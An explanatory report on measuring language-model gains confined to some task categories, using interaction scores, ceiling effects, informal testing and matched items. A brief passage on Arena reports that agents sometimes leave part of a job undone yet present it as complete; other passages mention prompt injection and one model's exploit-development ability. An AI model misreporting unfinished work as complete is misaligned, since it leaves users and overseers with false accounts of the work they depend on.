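# Detecting language model improvements that appear only in some kinds of task

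## What it means for an improvement to be confined to some tasks

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to its language model GPT-3.5. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, and developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation but appeared once a task was complex enough (reported in Fortune, 2023). On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

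A person who chatted with both models could reasonably conclude that little had changed, while a person who gave them the bar exam could conclude that a lot had, and each would be right about the tasks they tried. OpenAI did not say how complex a task had to be before the difference appeared, or how it had compared the casual conversations, so its remark is a developer's impression rather than a measurement. The remark does describe the subject of this report, a confined gain, which is an improvement between two models that is clearly larger in one category of task than in the others. There may still be some improvement in the other categories.

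### Tokens, benchmarks, items and categories

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Anthropic estimates that a token is about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide* explains that everything the user types and everything the model replies count towards it.

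Two models can differ over a very wide range of input lengths that a typed question never reaches. GPT-4 launched with a context window of 8,192 tokens, and OpenAI gave some customers a version with 32,768 tokens, or about 50 pages. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 now take 1 million tokens in a chat, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which is more than 120 times as many as the standard GPT-4 took at launch. A typed question of 100 tokens fills one ten-thousandth of that window.

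A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing what models can do. An item is one of these problems together with the rule for scoring the answer. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right, averaged over attempts if it tries each item more than once. A category is a group of items that share a stated property, such as the length of the input or the number of steps in the task.

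Splitting a benchmark into categories is standard advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators. It advises them to check whether the ability they want to measure has sub-components and, if so, to measure those separately.

### A worked case: BioMysteryBench

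Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark the company built for bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Experts wrote 99 questions about real data sets, such as which gene the researchers had disabled in a set of samples, or which virus had infected a patient. The answers come from known facts about the data, not from anyone's analysis of it. For the virus question, a separate laboratory test had confirmed the infection. A question can therefore have a definite right answer even if no human can work it out from the data.

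Anthropic then gave each question to as many as five experts. At least one expert solved 76 of the questions, and Anthropic labels these human-solvable. Nobody solved the other 23, the human-difficult ones. The company reports a separate score for each category, and in May 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the document on testing that accompanied the model's release, gave these results:

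| Category | Claude Opus 4.7 (old) | Claude Opus 4.8 (new) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-solvable problems | 78.9% | 80.4% | 1.5 points |
| Human-difficult problems | 24.7% | 40.0% | 15.3 points |

The gains are in percentage points, meaning one percentage minus the other. (In relative terms the new model's score on the difficult problems is 62% higher than the old one's, which sounds like a different result and is the same one.)

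A gain of 15.3 points on difficult problems does not by itself make a confined gain, because the new model might have gained as much everywhere. The comparison needs a control category: one in which nobody expects a special gain. Here the human-solvable problems can play that part, since they share the subject, the tools and the method of scoring. The number of interest is then the interaction:

**Interaction = (new − old in the category of interest) − (new − old in the control category)**

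For BioMysteryBench, the interaction is (40.0 − 24.7) − (80.4 − 78.9) = 15.3 − 1.5 = 13.8 points. Opus 4.8 gained 13.8 points more on the problems that no expert solved than on the problems that at least one expert solved. An interaction of zero would mean equal gains in both categories, and a negative one would mean a larger gain in the control category.

A single overall score would have obscured how much the gains differ between the two categories. When the categories are weighted by their number of questions (76 and 23), Opus 4.7 scores about 66.3% overall and Opus 4.8 about 71.0%. That gain of 4.7 points is three times the gain on the solvable problems and less than a third of the gain on the difficult ones.

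The 13.8 figure is uncertain because it rests on only 23 difficult questions, and it might shrink or grow if the scores were put on a different scale. The scores also mean somewhat different things in the two categories. Each model tried every question five times, so a score of 40% could come from solving two fifths of the questions every time or from solving all of them two times in five. Anthropic examined this for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of the human-solvable problems that the model solved at least once, it solved 86% in at least four of its five attempts. For the human-difficult problems, that share fell to 44%, and the model solved another 44% only once or twice. A good part of a score on the difficult set can therefore come from problems that the model does not solve reliably.

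By July, when Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it had removed three human-solvable and six human-difficult problems from the benchmark after outside feedback. On the revised benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% on the human-solvable problems and 42.4% on the human-difficult ones, while Opus 5 scored 90.1% and 49.4%. Opus 5 therefore gained 1.6 points on the solvable problems and 7.0 on the difficult ones. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 5.4 points, which is in the same direction as before but much smaller.

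The same model's score rose from 80.4% to 88.5%. Removing three problems out of 76 could have raised it to at most 83.7%, so something else about the test must have changed too, perhaps one of the run conditions (the settings under which a model is tested, such as how long it may reason). Someone collecting scores from published documents who took the May scores for Opus 4.7 and the July scores for Opus 4.8 would get an interaction of 17.7 − 9.6 = 8.1 points instead of 13.8. All four scores in the formula have to come from the same items under the same conditions.

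### Four patterns that can share one average

Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model on equal numbers of short questions and questions about long documents. The scores below are invented. In every row, the average over both categories rises by 8 points.

| Pattern | Long documents, old → new | Short questions, old → new | Change in average | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General gain | 40 → 48 | 60 → 68 | +8 | 0 |
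| Confined gain | 40 → 55 | 60 → 61 | +8 | +14 |
| Gain hidden by a ceiling | 40 → 55 | 97 → 98 | +8 | +14 |
| Gain in one category, loss in the other | 40 → 62 | 60 → 54 | +8 | +28 |

The choice of test items hardly matters for detecting a general gain, and enough short questions would detect it as well as anything else, but they show almost nothing of a confined gain. Real releases often mix the two. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its capability tests, but the size of the gain varied widely. Opus 4.8 scored 1.9 points higher on a test of analysing gene activity across slices of tissue, and 20.5 points higher on questions that require finding and reading patents.

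The ceiling row has the same interaction as the confined gain, so the two are easy to confuse. A ceiling is a score so near the maximum that further improvement cannot show. If the old model already answers 97% of the short questions correctly, the new one can gain three points at most, however much better it has become. The evaluator cannot tell from these scores whether the improvement extends to short questions, and would need harder short questions to find out.

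The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100%, because some items are impossible to get right. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one model's hacking ability, puts the limit at 95% for one benchmark, since about 5% of its items describe the task too vaguely. For another benchmark, where models must take control of a program through a known flaw, it puts the limit at 65%, because the flaws in the remaining items probably do not allow such an attack.

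BioMysteryBench may have a mild ceiling effect. In the July results, four Claude models scored between 87.5% and 90.1% on the human-solvable problems and between 34.1% and 49.4% on the human-difficult ones. Either the models are almost equal on the human-solvable problems, or those problems have become too easy to separate them. Some of the 5.4-point interaction in July could therefore be a ceiling effect. This is less likely in the May figures, where scores were around 80%, but still possible.

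A ceiling in the category of interest can also hide a confined gain. Epoch AI reports that when people first compared Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at hacking, the two models looked alike, but scores on many of the benchmarks were close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks, on which higher scores were still possible, showed a large gap. Items that are far too hard cause the same problem, since two models that both score near zero also look equal.

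The last row of the table has the largest interaction, but many users would regret switching to that model because it has become worse at short questions. An evaluator who reported only the interaction, or only the average, would miss this, so any report of a confined gain should include all four scores. Such losses do occur alongside gains. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 on factual questions but made up factual claims slightly more often. An evaluator can tell from scores alone that the gain and the loss arrived in the same release, but not that the gain caused the loss.

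An overall score can also stay the same while a model improves on some tasks and gets worse on others. Vals AI, which tests and ranks many companies' models, gives each model one overall score in *BioMysteryBench* (2026), and in November 2026 Claude Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5 both scored 79.26%. The two may be equally good on both kinds of problem in the benchmark, but its revised version has 73 human-solvable problems and 17 human-difficult ones, so a fall of one percentage point on the solvable problems would cancel a rise of more than four points on the difficult ones.

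### Who needs to know

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is intended for developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI systems. It also lists buyers among those who read the results. An improvement confined to some tasks matters to each of these groups for a different reason.

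For users and buyers, whether an improvement is confined to some tasks matters mostly because of price. On the Vals AI ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 79.63% at $0.37 per task and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 79.26% at $2.95. Those figures don't justify paying about eight times as much for Opus 5.5. It might be worth the price to a laboratory that works mainly on problems that humans find difficult, if it were better at those, but the laboratory can't tell that from the overall score.

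Developers need to know what an update has made worse as well as what it has improved. Opus 4.8 beat its predecessor on nearly all capability tests, but Anthropic found that in several settings it was somewhat less robust against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. The company's additional safeguards closed the gap in practice, which it could check because it had tested prompt injection separately.

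Whether an improvement is confined to some tasks matters most when evaluators must judge if a model has reached a dangerous capability, because the danger may lie in one narrow skill. A cyberattack usually requires two skills: finding a flaw in a piece of software and developing an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to break in. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

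The evidence of improvement was much weaker for finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations rose steeply after Mythos Preview's release, but so did spending on searching for them, and earlier models were already good at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

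In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a step-change, and give it as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to the model instead of releasing it generally. An evaluator who had tested only whether the model could find flaws might have seen little reason to restrict it. Anthropic also distinguished between finding and exploiting flaws when it assessed Opus 5, which it found better than Opus 4.8 at finding them but far behind the later Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 search source code for flaws, which is useful for defence, but still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers use more.

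## Why informal testing and small prompt sets miss these improvements

When a new language model comes out, many people type a few questions into it and compare the answers with what they remember of the old model. This can miss an improvement limited to some kinds of task. The questions rarely come from the category that improved, and if a few do, averaging over all the questions dilutes the gain. Many questions are so easy that the old model already answered them correctly. And if the improvement is in long pieces of work, reading and checking them takes too much time.

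### Rare categories and diluted averages

Suppose that 5% of a person's requests to a model involve long documents. The old model handles 40% of these correctly and the new one handles 70%, including all those the old one got right. Their results on other requests are the same. The average over all requests therefore rises by 0.05 × (70 − 40) = 1.5 points.

The person now tries 20 requests, picked at random from ordinary use. Each has a 95% chance of not involving a long document, so:

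**Chance that the trial contains no long document = 0.95^20 = 36%**

Even a trial with a long document in it may show nothing, because the new model does better on only 30% of them. A random request therefore has a 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% chance of getting a better answer, and:

**Chance of seeing at least one improved answer = 1 − 0.985^20 = 26%**

About three trials in four would show no improvement. The person would need about 200 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one improved answer. Twenty requests that all involve long documents would give a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.7^20) of seeing at least one, and six on average.

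One improved answer proves little anyway, since a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. It also changes the score of a 20-question trial by 5 points, more than three times the true rise in the average. (A later section explains how many items a proper test needs.)

Large benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. In *Lecture 12* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert reports that when his team ran 14 models three times each, a single model's score typically varied by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark. As a rule, he treats a gap of about one point between the scores in two press releases as noise. On the noisier benchmarks, a real rise of 1.5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

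Dilution happens with real models too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* reports index scores of 157 for that model and 156 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But the score on chess puzzles rose from 21% to 41%. Other benchmarks moved less. For example, the score on the hardest tier of one mathematics benchmark rose from 27% to 32%. The index is not a plain average, and the chess example was chosen after the results were known, but anyone who looked only at the index would have thought the two models almost equal.

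How rare a category is depends on what people use the model for. One large public record of this use comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* gives the shares of several kinds of prompt in mid-2025, and LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* adds the share that probably came from experts in their field. The last column applies the calculation above to these shares.

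| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Chance that 20 random prompts contain none |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 37.3% | under 0.1% |
| Multi-turn (part of a longer conversation) | 17.8% | 2% |
| Long query | 13.5% | 6% |
| Expert | 5.5% | 32% |

The shares are approximate because a language model assigns the labels. In LMArena's check, that model labelled as hard only 60% of the prompts that at least two of four larger models had labelled hard. A query that counts as long on a chat site may be far shorter than the hundreds of thousands of tokens that current models accept.

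Very long inputs are much more common in work with agents, which are models that use tools such as web search to do a job in many steps, than in chat. Arena (2026), which describes how Arena ranks agents, reports that about 32% of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input, and 8% with at least a million. Chatting with a model is therefore a poor test of how well it will work as an agent.

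### Easy prompts and long outputs

Even a prompt from the right category can miss an improvement if older models already answer it correctly. Sean Goedecke's *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* gives the example of a question about where a ball is after someone puts it in a box and the box in a pocket. Questions like this used to trip models up, but Goedecke thinks current models are too strong for them. Testers can look for trickier puzzles, but many strong models fail particular trick questions for no obvious reason, so the results are a less reliable measure of capability.

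A person's own ability can also limit which improvements they notice. Goedecke would lose at chess to programs from the early 1980s, and modern programs have about twice the rating of those. If he judged only by his own games, progress would seem to stop once the programs beat him every time. Similarly, a person may see rapid improvement until a model matches their own ability in a subject, and very little after that.

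Something similar may be happening in everyday chat. On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Text Arena* board (2026), which had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models, rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 and Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model, at 1,502. Most chats may be too easy to separate the two, voters may be unable to tell which answer is better, or they may care more about style, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

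Long outputs also take a long time to check. Agents on Arena write roughly 1,000 lines of code per coding session. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading 20 sessions from each of two models would take 100 hours. Skimming is risky because Arena finds that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present the result as complete.

Arena assigns models to sessions at random instead of asking people to compare two agents' work and vote. It records signals such as whether the user marks the job a success, praises the result or complains about it. This takes much less work than reading all the code, but it depends on users noticing what went wrong.

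### Personal questions and first impressions

Informal testing is also called vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working. Most respondents (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages probably don't hold for users in general.

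The team also tested whether a user's choice of prompts can change which model wins. They rewrote short programming problems to suit four imaginary users and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For the user who was a beginner, GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on the original problems, but 77% on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the problems without fitting them to the user raised its win rate only to 6%.

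Both competing models were among the judges. Arena found in September 2026 that language models acting as judges pick their own answers 70% more often than people pick those answers, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. But the same judges scored the original and the rewritten problems, so their bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

First impressions can also mislead because a new model may have early faults unrelated to its ability, and people often use it with instructions they wrote for the old one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* collects reactions from the days after that model's release in April 2026. One user could describe a software feature and have it working half an hour later, while another, designing web pages, saw many small mistakes and no real improvement. A third disliked the model at first, then rewrote the standing instructions and found it much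 better than Opus 4.6. The model also had faults at launch, including an unnecessary malware warning.

General opinion can also be wrong. Goedecke recalls that most people were disappointed by GPT-5 when it came out. Three months later, he considered it very strong for agent work and preferred a version of it for his own programming.

### Crowd voting and category boards

Arena's votes avoid some of these problems. Voters don't learn which models they are comparing until they have voted, and there are enough votes to even out individual tastes. The overall ranking still dilutes a gain confined to some kinds of prompt, because it mixes all kinds together, so the site also ranks models by category. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) announced a leaderboard for prompts that met at least six of seven criteria, such as complexity and domain knowledge. About 20%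 of prompts qualified at the time. The expert leaderboard followed in November 2025.

Rankings can change a great deal from one board to another. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with xAI's Grok 4.1 in December 2025:

| Board | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Opus 4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 1,460 | 1,465 | −5 |
| Expert prompts | 1,545 | 1,440 | +105 |

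On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 5-point lead wins about 51% of votes, and one with a 105-point lead wins about 65%. The interaction is 105 − (−5) = 110 points, a difference that the general board does not show. These are rival models, but the calculation is the same for an old and a new version.

Expert prompts seem to separate models better in general. LMArena drew random samples of all prompts and of hard prompts with as many votes as the expert board had, because ratings scatter more by chance when there are fewer votes. The ratings of the top 30 models then spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts.

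Mowshowitz reproduces Arena's announced ranks for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, both with extended reasoning switched on. Opus 4.7 was first overall and Opus 4.6 second. On expert prompts they were first and third, and in creative writing second and third. A commentator who looked at the category results saw that Opus 4.7 had improved on Opus 4.6 in science and coding but was worse at following instructions and at administrative work.

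Ranks are a poor measure of a gain confined to some kinds of task, because a model can climb two places with a tiny improvement if its rivals are close together. Ratings are more useful because they show the size of the gain. For instance, Opus 4.7 scored 37 points higher than its predecessor on LMArena's separate coding leaderboard.

Even the category boards measure voters' preferences, and voters don't always prefer the correct answer. Arena responded in July 2026 with a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy. The mix of prompts also changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into comparisons between two models in March 2026, and started counting those votes in May. Those votes come from longer, harder prompts with more earlier conversation. A model's overall rating can therefore shift because the prompts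 have changed.

### Do benchmarks or users notice more?

By spring 2025, some people who built products on language models had stopped trusting benchmark gains. One start-up, which used models to search large codebases for security flaws, had seen its results improve sharply in 2024 when it switched to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then tried nearly every major release that followed. Two later versions of Sonnet brought small improvements, but no other release made a significant difference to its private test scores or its developers' ability to find flaws. Founders of other start-ups described the same experience, even as public benchmark scores kept rising.

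The gains may have been real but limited to the short, self-contained problems found in most benchmarks at the time. Or the start-up may have been getting less out of the new models than it could have. A developer in the same line of work had seen similar results but suspected that OpenAI's reasoning models needed different prompts.

Martin Alderson argues in *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?* that benchmarks miss large gains. Alderson also calls chat a terrible way to evaluate models, and at first noticed no difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Opus 4.5. But in sustained programming work, Opus 4.5 could go for an hour or more without a serious mistake, which felt about five times as long as before. Alderson argues that most benchmarks have a model do a task alone and record only whether it passes, so they can't show that it needs less supervision.

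This is one programmer's impression, and Alderson knew which model was running, but Arena later found the same gap in its own measurements. Its score for how well agents respond to correction counted only whether they fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model got no credit for making fewer mistakes. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but the score didn't reflect this until Arena changed its method in September 2026.

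Mowshowitz went further than Alderson in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (March 2026), arguing that benchmarks had never been less useful for choosing between the best models and that the only way to compare them was to use them and collect reports from other users. Lambert holds a similar view. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with very close main benchmark scores, and people found the differences that mattered by using them.

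But Mowshowitz also says that the reports will contradict each other and that readers have to work through the contradictions. Two people who disagree may have tried different kinds of task. With Opus 4.7, readers could rarely resolve the contradictions, because few users described their tasks in enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

Judging a model by using it is also slow. Goedecke thinks the best test is to give a model the problems the tester is working on, but the tester also has to do the work to judge the model's solutions, so this takes months. Benchmarks of long tasks are quicker but expensive. In a lecture, Lambert put the cost of a thorough run of a modern set of agent benchmarks at over $100,000.

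### When a private test is good evidence

The best argument for informal testing comes from people who keep a hard task of their own and give it to every new model. Mowshowitz describes several such tests of Opus 4.7. In one, the journalist Kelsey Piper gives models 1,000 words of her unpublished fiction and asks who wrote it. Earlier models always guessed wrong. Opus 4.7 named her in five attempts out of five at its highest reasoning setting, though it was unreliable in the ordinary chat app. A model with a true success rate of 50% would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

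Others then repeated the test with their own writing. One user's text was newer than Opus 4.7's training data, so the model couldn't have memorised it. Opus 4.7 still guessed the author correctly, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 failed. The tests now included several examples of one kind of task, with results from other models for comparison, and they showed a gain that no standard benchmark was designed to measure.

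A user called Amaryllis has an unpublished story of roughly 46,000 tokens in which the characters lie to each other and get confused. Opus 4.7 was the first model to understand it consistently. On a public test of retrieving information from 256,000 tokens of text, however, Opus 4.7 scored 59.2%, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. These results are compatible because the two tasks involve different lengths and skills, and Mowshowitz believes that Opus 4.6 did well by reasoning for much longer than Opus 4.7 allows. But anyone who relied on the public test would have expected Opus 4.7 to be worse with long texts, when it was better for Amaryllis's purpose.

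These stories share a weakness because people are more likely to talk about a private test when a model finally passes it. Suppose 1,000 people each keep one hard question, and a new model that is no better than the old one has a 2% chance of getting each question right by luck. About 20 people will see the model answer their question correctly, and the other 980 will probably say nothing. Repeated attempts protect against this, so Piper's five correct answers in five attempts are much stronger evidence than a single success.

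A few habits turn a private test into evidence that other people can use. The tester writes down the tasks and scoring rules before the new model comes out, so that nobody can pick the tasks it happens to do well. The set includes at least ten or twenty tasks from the category of interest, plus some ordinary tasks as a control. Both models get every task several times, in fresh conversations and at comparable settings, so that the comparison doesn't rely on memories of the old model. Whoever scores the answers doesn't know which model wrote them. The tester reports every result, including the tasks on which the new model did worse, and keeps the tasks private so that they still work for the next test.

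In its announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic quotes a customer that tests models on its own set of 93 coding tasks. The new model raised the share of tasks solved by 13% compared with Opus 4.6, and it solved four tasks that neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 could. A random sample of 20 of the 93 tasks would have had a 37% chance of missing all four. However, Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and this one doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 failed any tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved.

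## Choosing the categories and building matched items

To find a confined gain, the evaluator needs a category of interest and a control category. Choosing them takes four steps.

1. Write down the suspected gain in one sentence, such as "the new model is better at answering questions about long documents".
2. Name the property of the task that should produce the gain, and put a number on it. Here the property is input length, and "long" might mean at least 200,000 tokens.
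3. Choose a control category that lacks the property but is otherwise as similar as possible, such as the same kinds of question about documents of under 8,000 tokens.
4. Fix both categories in a dated document before anyone sees a result.

A general-knowledge quiz would be a poor control for the long documents. Besides being shorter, it differs from them in subject, question style and scoring method, any of which could explain an unequal gain. The control items also need room for improvement. The human-solvable problems in BioMysteryBench had little left once models scored about 90% on them.

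The categories need fixing early because their boundaries are easy to move. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, models received the same questions with five different instructions, from answering at once to reasoning without a limit. The researchers had registered in advance that only the immediate answers would count as short. The other four conditions all counted as long, even one that asked for three steps or fewer. Another researcher could defend a different boundary. Five ordered conditions allow four boundaries, so someone who picked one after seeing the results would have four chances to find a difference. (Searching the results for unexpected categories is still worthwhile, but a gain found that way needs confirming on new items.)

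### Sorting items by subject

The simplest way to define categories is by subject. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. BenchHub labels each question with one or more of six broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. It also labels the skill required (knowledge, reasoning or value judgement) and whether the question concerns a particular culture.

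Labelling individual questions is worthwhile because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. About 65% of the English questions fall outside their benchmark's stated subjects. For example, ToolBench, which tests whether models can use software tools, includes questions that require knowledge of old basketball rosters.

The BenchHub team tested 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions and looked at pairs of models with overall scores within 5 points of each other. The median difference in overall score was 1.24 points. But when the team took the difference within each subject, ignored which model was ahead and averaged over the subjects, the median was 4.70 points. It was 5.02 points for skills and 4.49 for culture. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models are a typical pair:

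| Subject | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 84.7% | 75.1% | +9.6 |
| Science | 82.9% | 81.6% | +1.3 |
| Humanities and social science | 69.8% | 72.3% | −2.5 |
| Social intelligence | 53.2% | 57.7% | −4.5 |
| Culture | 64.7% | 69.8% | −5.1 |
| Art and sports | 61.0% | 66.2% | −5.2 |

The six differences average 4.7 points if the signs are ignored. In an overall score, the positive and negative ones largely cancel out.

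Some of this could be noise, since each category has fewer questions than the whole test. If two equally good models each answer a share p of the questions correctly, and the category has n questions, then:

**Typical gap from chance alone ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Noise from small samples explains very little of the finding for broad subjects. The six subjects have about 5,500 questions each on average. With p at 65%, the typical gap due to chance is 0.7 points for 5,500 questions and 1.7 points for 1,000. Chance adds less than this to the average gap because it narrows some real gaps and widens others. Even with only 1,000 questions per subject, it would account for roughly a third of a point of the 4.7 points.

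Sculpture, one of the narrow subjects, probably has only 14 questions, because every published score for it is a multiple of one fourteenth. With so few questions, the typical chance gap is about 14 points. One model scored 100% on sculpture and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 85.7%, a difference of two questions.

A more serious problem with the broad subjects is that the differences between them may be real but have little to do with subject matter. The scoring software could not find a final answer in 13% of the English responses from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and counted them as wrong. In Korean the share was 98%, which fell to 1% after the team improved the software. If one subject has more questions in a format that a model handles badly, the model will look weak in that subject.

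A difference between subjects can also come from the skills their questions test. Qwen3-30B is 6.2 points ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B on reasoning questions and 2.7 points behind on knowledge questions. Its lead in technology may arise because many of the technology questions require reasoning.

Anyone who builds categories from existing benchmarks should check the labels and look for duplicates. The language model that labels BenchHub's questions got the subject right 87% of the time in a validation test. Wrong labels make the category of interest and the control more alike, which usually makes a gain confined to one category look smaller than it is. BenchHub also reports 285 pairs of almost identical questions in different English benchmarks, so the same question could end up in both categories.

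### Sorting items by what the task demands

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines categories by what a model has to do. Each category, called a capability slice, is a group of items with similar labels on four points.

- **Background condition:** what information the model needs, and where it is.
- **Task type:** what the question asks for.
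- **Solving operation:** what the model must do to get from the information to the answer, such as arithmetic or combining evidence.
- **Output constraint:** what form the answer must take, and how it is scored.

One example slice contains questions that depend on a whole passage, ask about its meaning, require combining evidence from several places, and accept only an exact answer. The questions can come from any benchmark. Two language models label each item independently, and people settle the disagreements.

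The label for output constraints proved useful when the team trained a model further and its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 47% in relative terms. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training had stopped it from learning where to end, and this looked like a decline in reasoning. Correcting the fault without changing the training data raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4, higher than before the extra training.

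The same fault could create a false gain that appears only in reasoning. If an old model had the fault and its successor did not, the successor would seem to have improved by 41 points at reasoning. A control category with the same output format but easy reasoning would reveal the mistake, because its scores would rise too.

Labelling tasks by operation gets closer to the cause of a gain than labelling them by subject, but it takes more judgement. Li and colleagues tell annotators to mark only the operations on the shortest route to the answer, but a model may take another route, such as remembering the answer or writing a program to find it.

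### Sorting items by difficulty

An evaluator can also sort items by how often models or people solve them, without deciding what makes them hard. Anthropic divided BioMysteryBench this way, using human experts' results. The results used for sorting should not come from the models being compared, because sorting by those models' own failures can make a gain appear in only some categories when there was no real improvement.

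Suppose an old model and a new model each have a 50% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly. The evaluator runs the old model once and labels the 50 or so questions it missed "hard" and the rest "easy". On the hard questions, the old model's score is 0% by definition, and the new model scores about 50%. On the easy questions, the old model's score is 100%, and the new model again scores about 50%. The interaction, which is the gain on hard questions minus the gain on easy ones, is about 50 − (−50) = 100 points, and all of it comes from sorting the questions by the old model's results.

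Rerunning the old model and using only its new attempts in the comparison removes this luck, but some bias remains. Every model has its own gaps in knowledge, and sorting by the old model's failures puts the questions that hit its gaps into the hard category. A new model with as many gaps in different places would do better on those questions.

Anthropic avoided the problem in a study of agents working in teams. It used BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 problems that involve finding obscure facts on the web. For each problem, Anthropic worked out how often ten earlier variants of Claude had found the answer, leaving out Claude Opus 4.8, the model it was testing. It then compared how long Opus 4.8 took as a single agent and as a team of five.

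On the easiest search problems, which the earlier variants always solved, the team was no faster. Anthropic thinks coordination took about as much time as working in parallel saved. On problems that the earlier variants solved less than half the time, the median speed-up was about threefold. A test on a few easy problems would have missed this improvement.

Over the whole benchmark, the team took 20% of the single agent's time and scored slightly higher (85.4% against 84.3%). The average speed-up can exceed the median speed-up on hard problems because the slowest problems, where the team helped most, have the largest effect on the average time.

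Anthropic compared two ways of running one model, so any bias in the difficulty ranking affected both in much the same way. The ranking would be less suitable for comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, because the ten variants are close relatives of Opus 4.7, and may include it, so they probably share some of its weaknesses. Models from other companies would be a fairer measure of difficulty.

Ranking problems by difficulty also doesn't explain why the gain is larger on hard ones. Hard BrowseComp problems tend to need long searches, and a long search gives five agents more work to divide. An easy problem with a long search might benefit just as much. To find out, an evaluator would have to vary search length alone.

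### One question in eight versions

Items taken from existing benchmarks rarely differ in only one property. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analysed the scores of four models on long texts and separated input length from evidence scope (roughly, how much of the text the answer depends on) and reasoning depth. For each property, the study compared scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles within a task. Scores at the higher percentile were 1.66 points lower for length, 2.14 for scope and 1.60 for depth.

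The effects also varied between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher when the scope was wider, while the other three models scored lower. If the long items in a test also had a wider scope, Gemini could seem unusually good with long inputs for a reason unrelated to length.

Matched items avoid this because they are versions of one task that differ only in the property being tested. For example, an evaluator can start with a question about a company's records, such as "Which warehouse is crate 17 in on Friday?", and vary three of its properties.

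- **Input length:** the short version contains 2,000 tokens of records. The long version hides the same records among 200,000 tokens about other crates.
- **Number of steps:** in the one-step version, the records state where the crate is on Friday. In the many-step version, they give its location on Monday and eight later moves.
- **Number of constraints:** the model either just names the warehouse or names it in a note that must follow ten rules about length, wording and layout.

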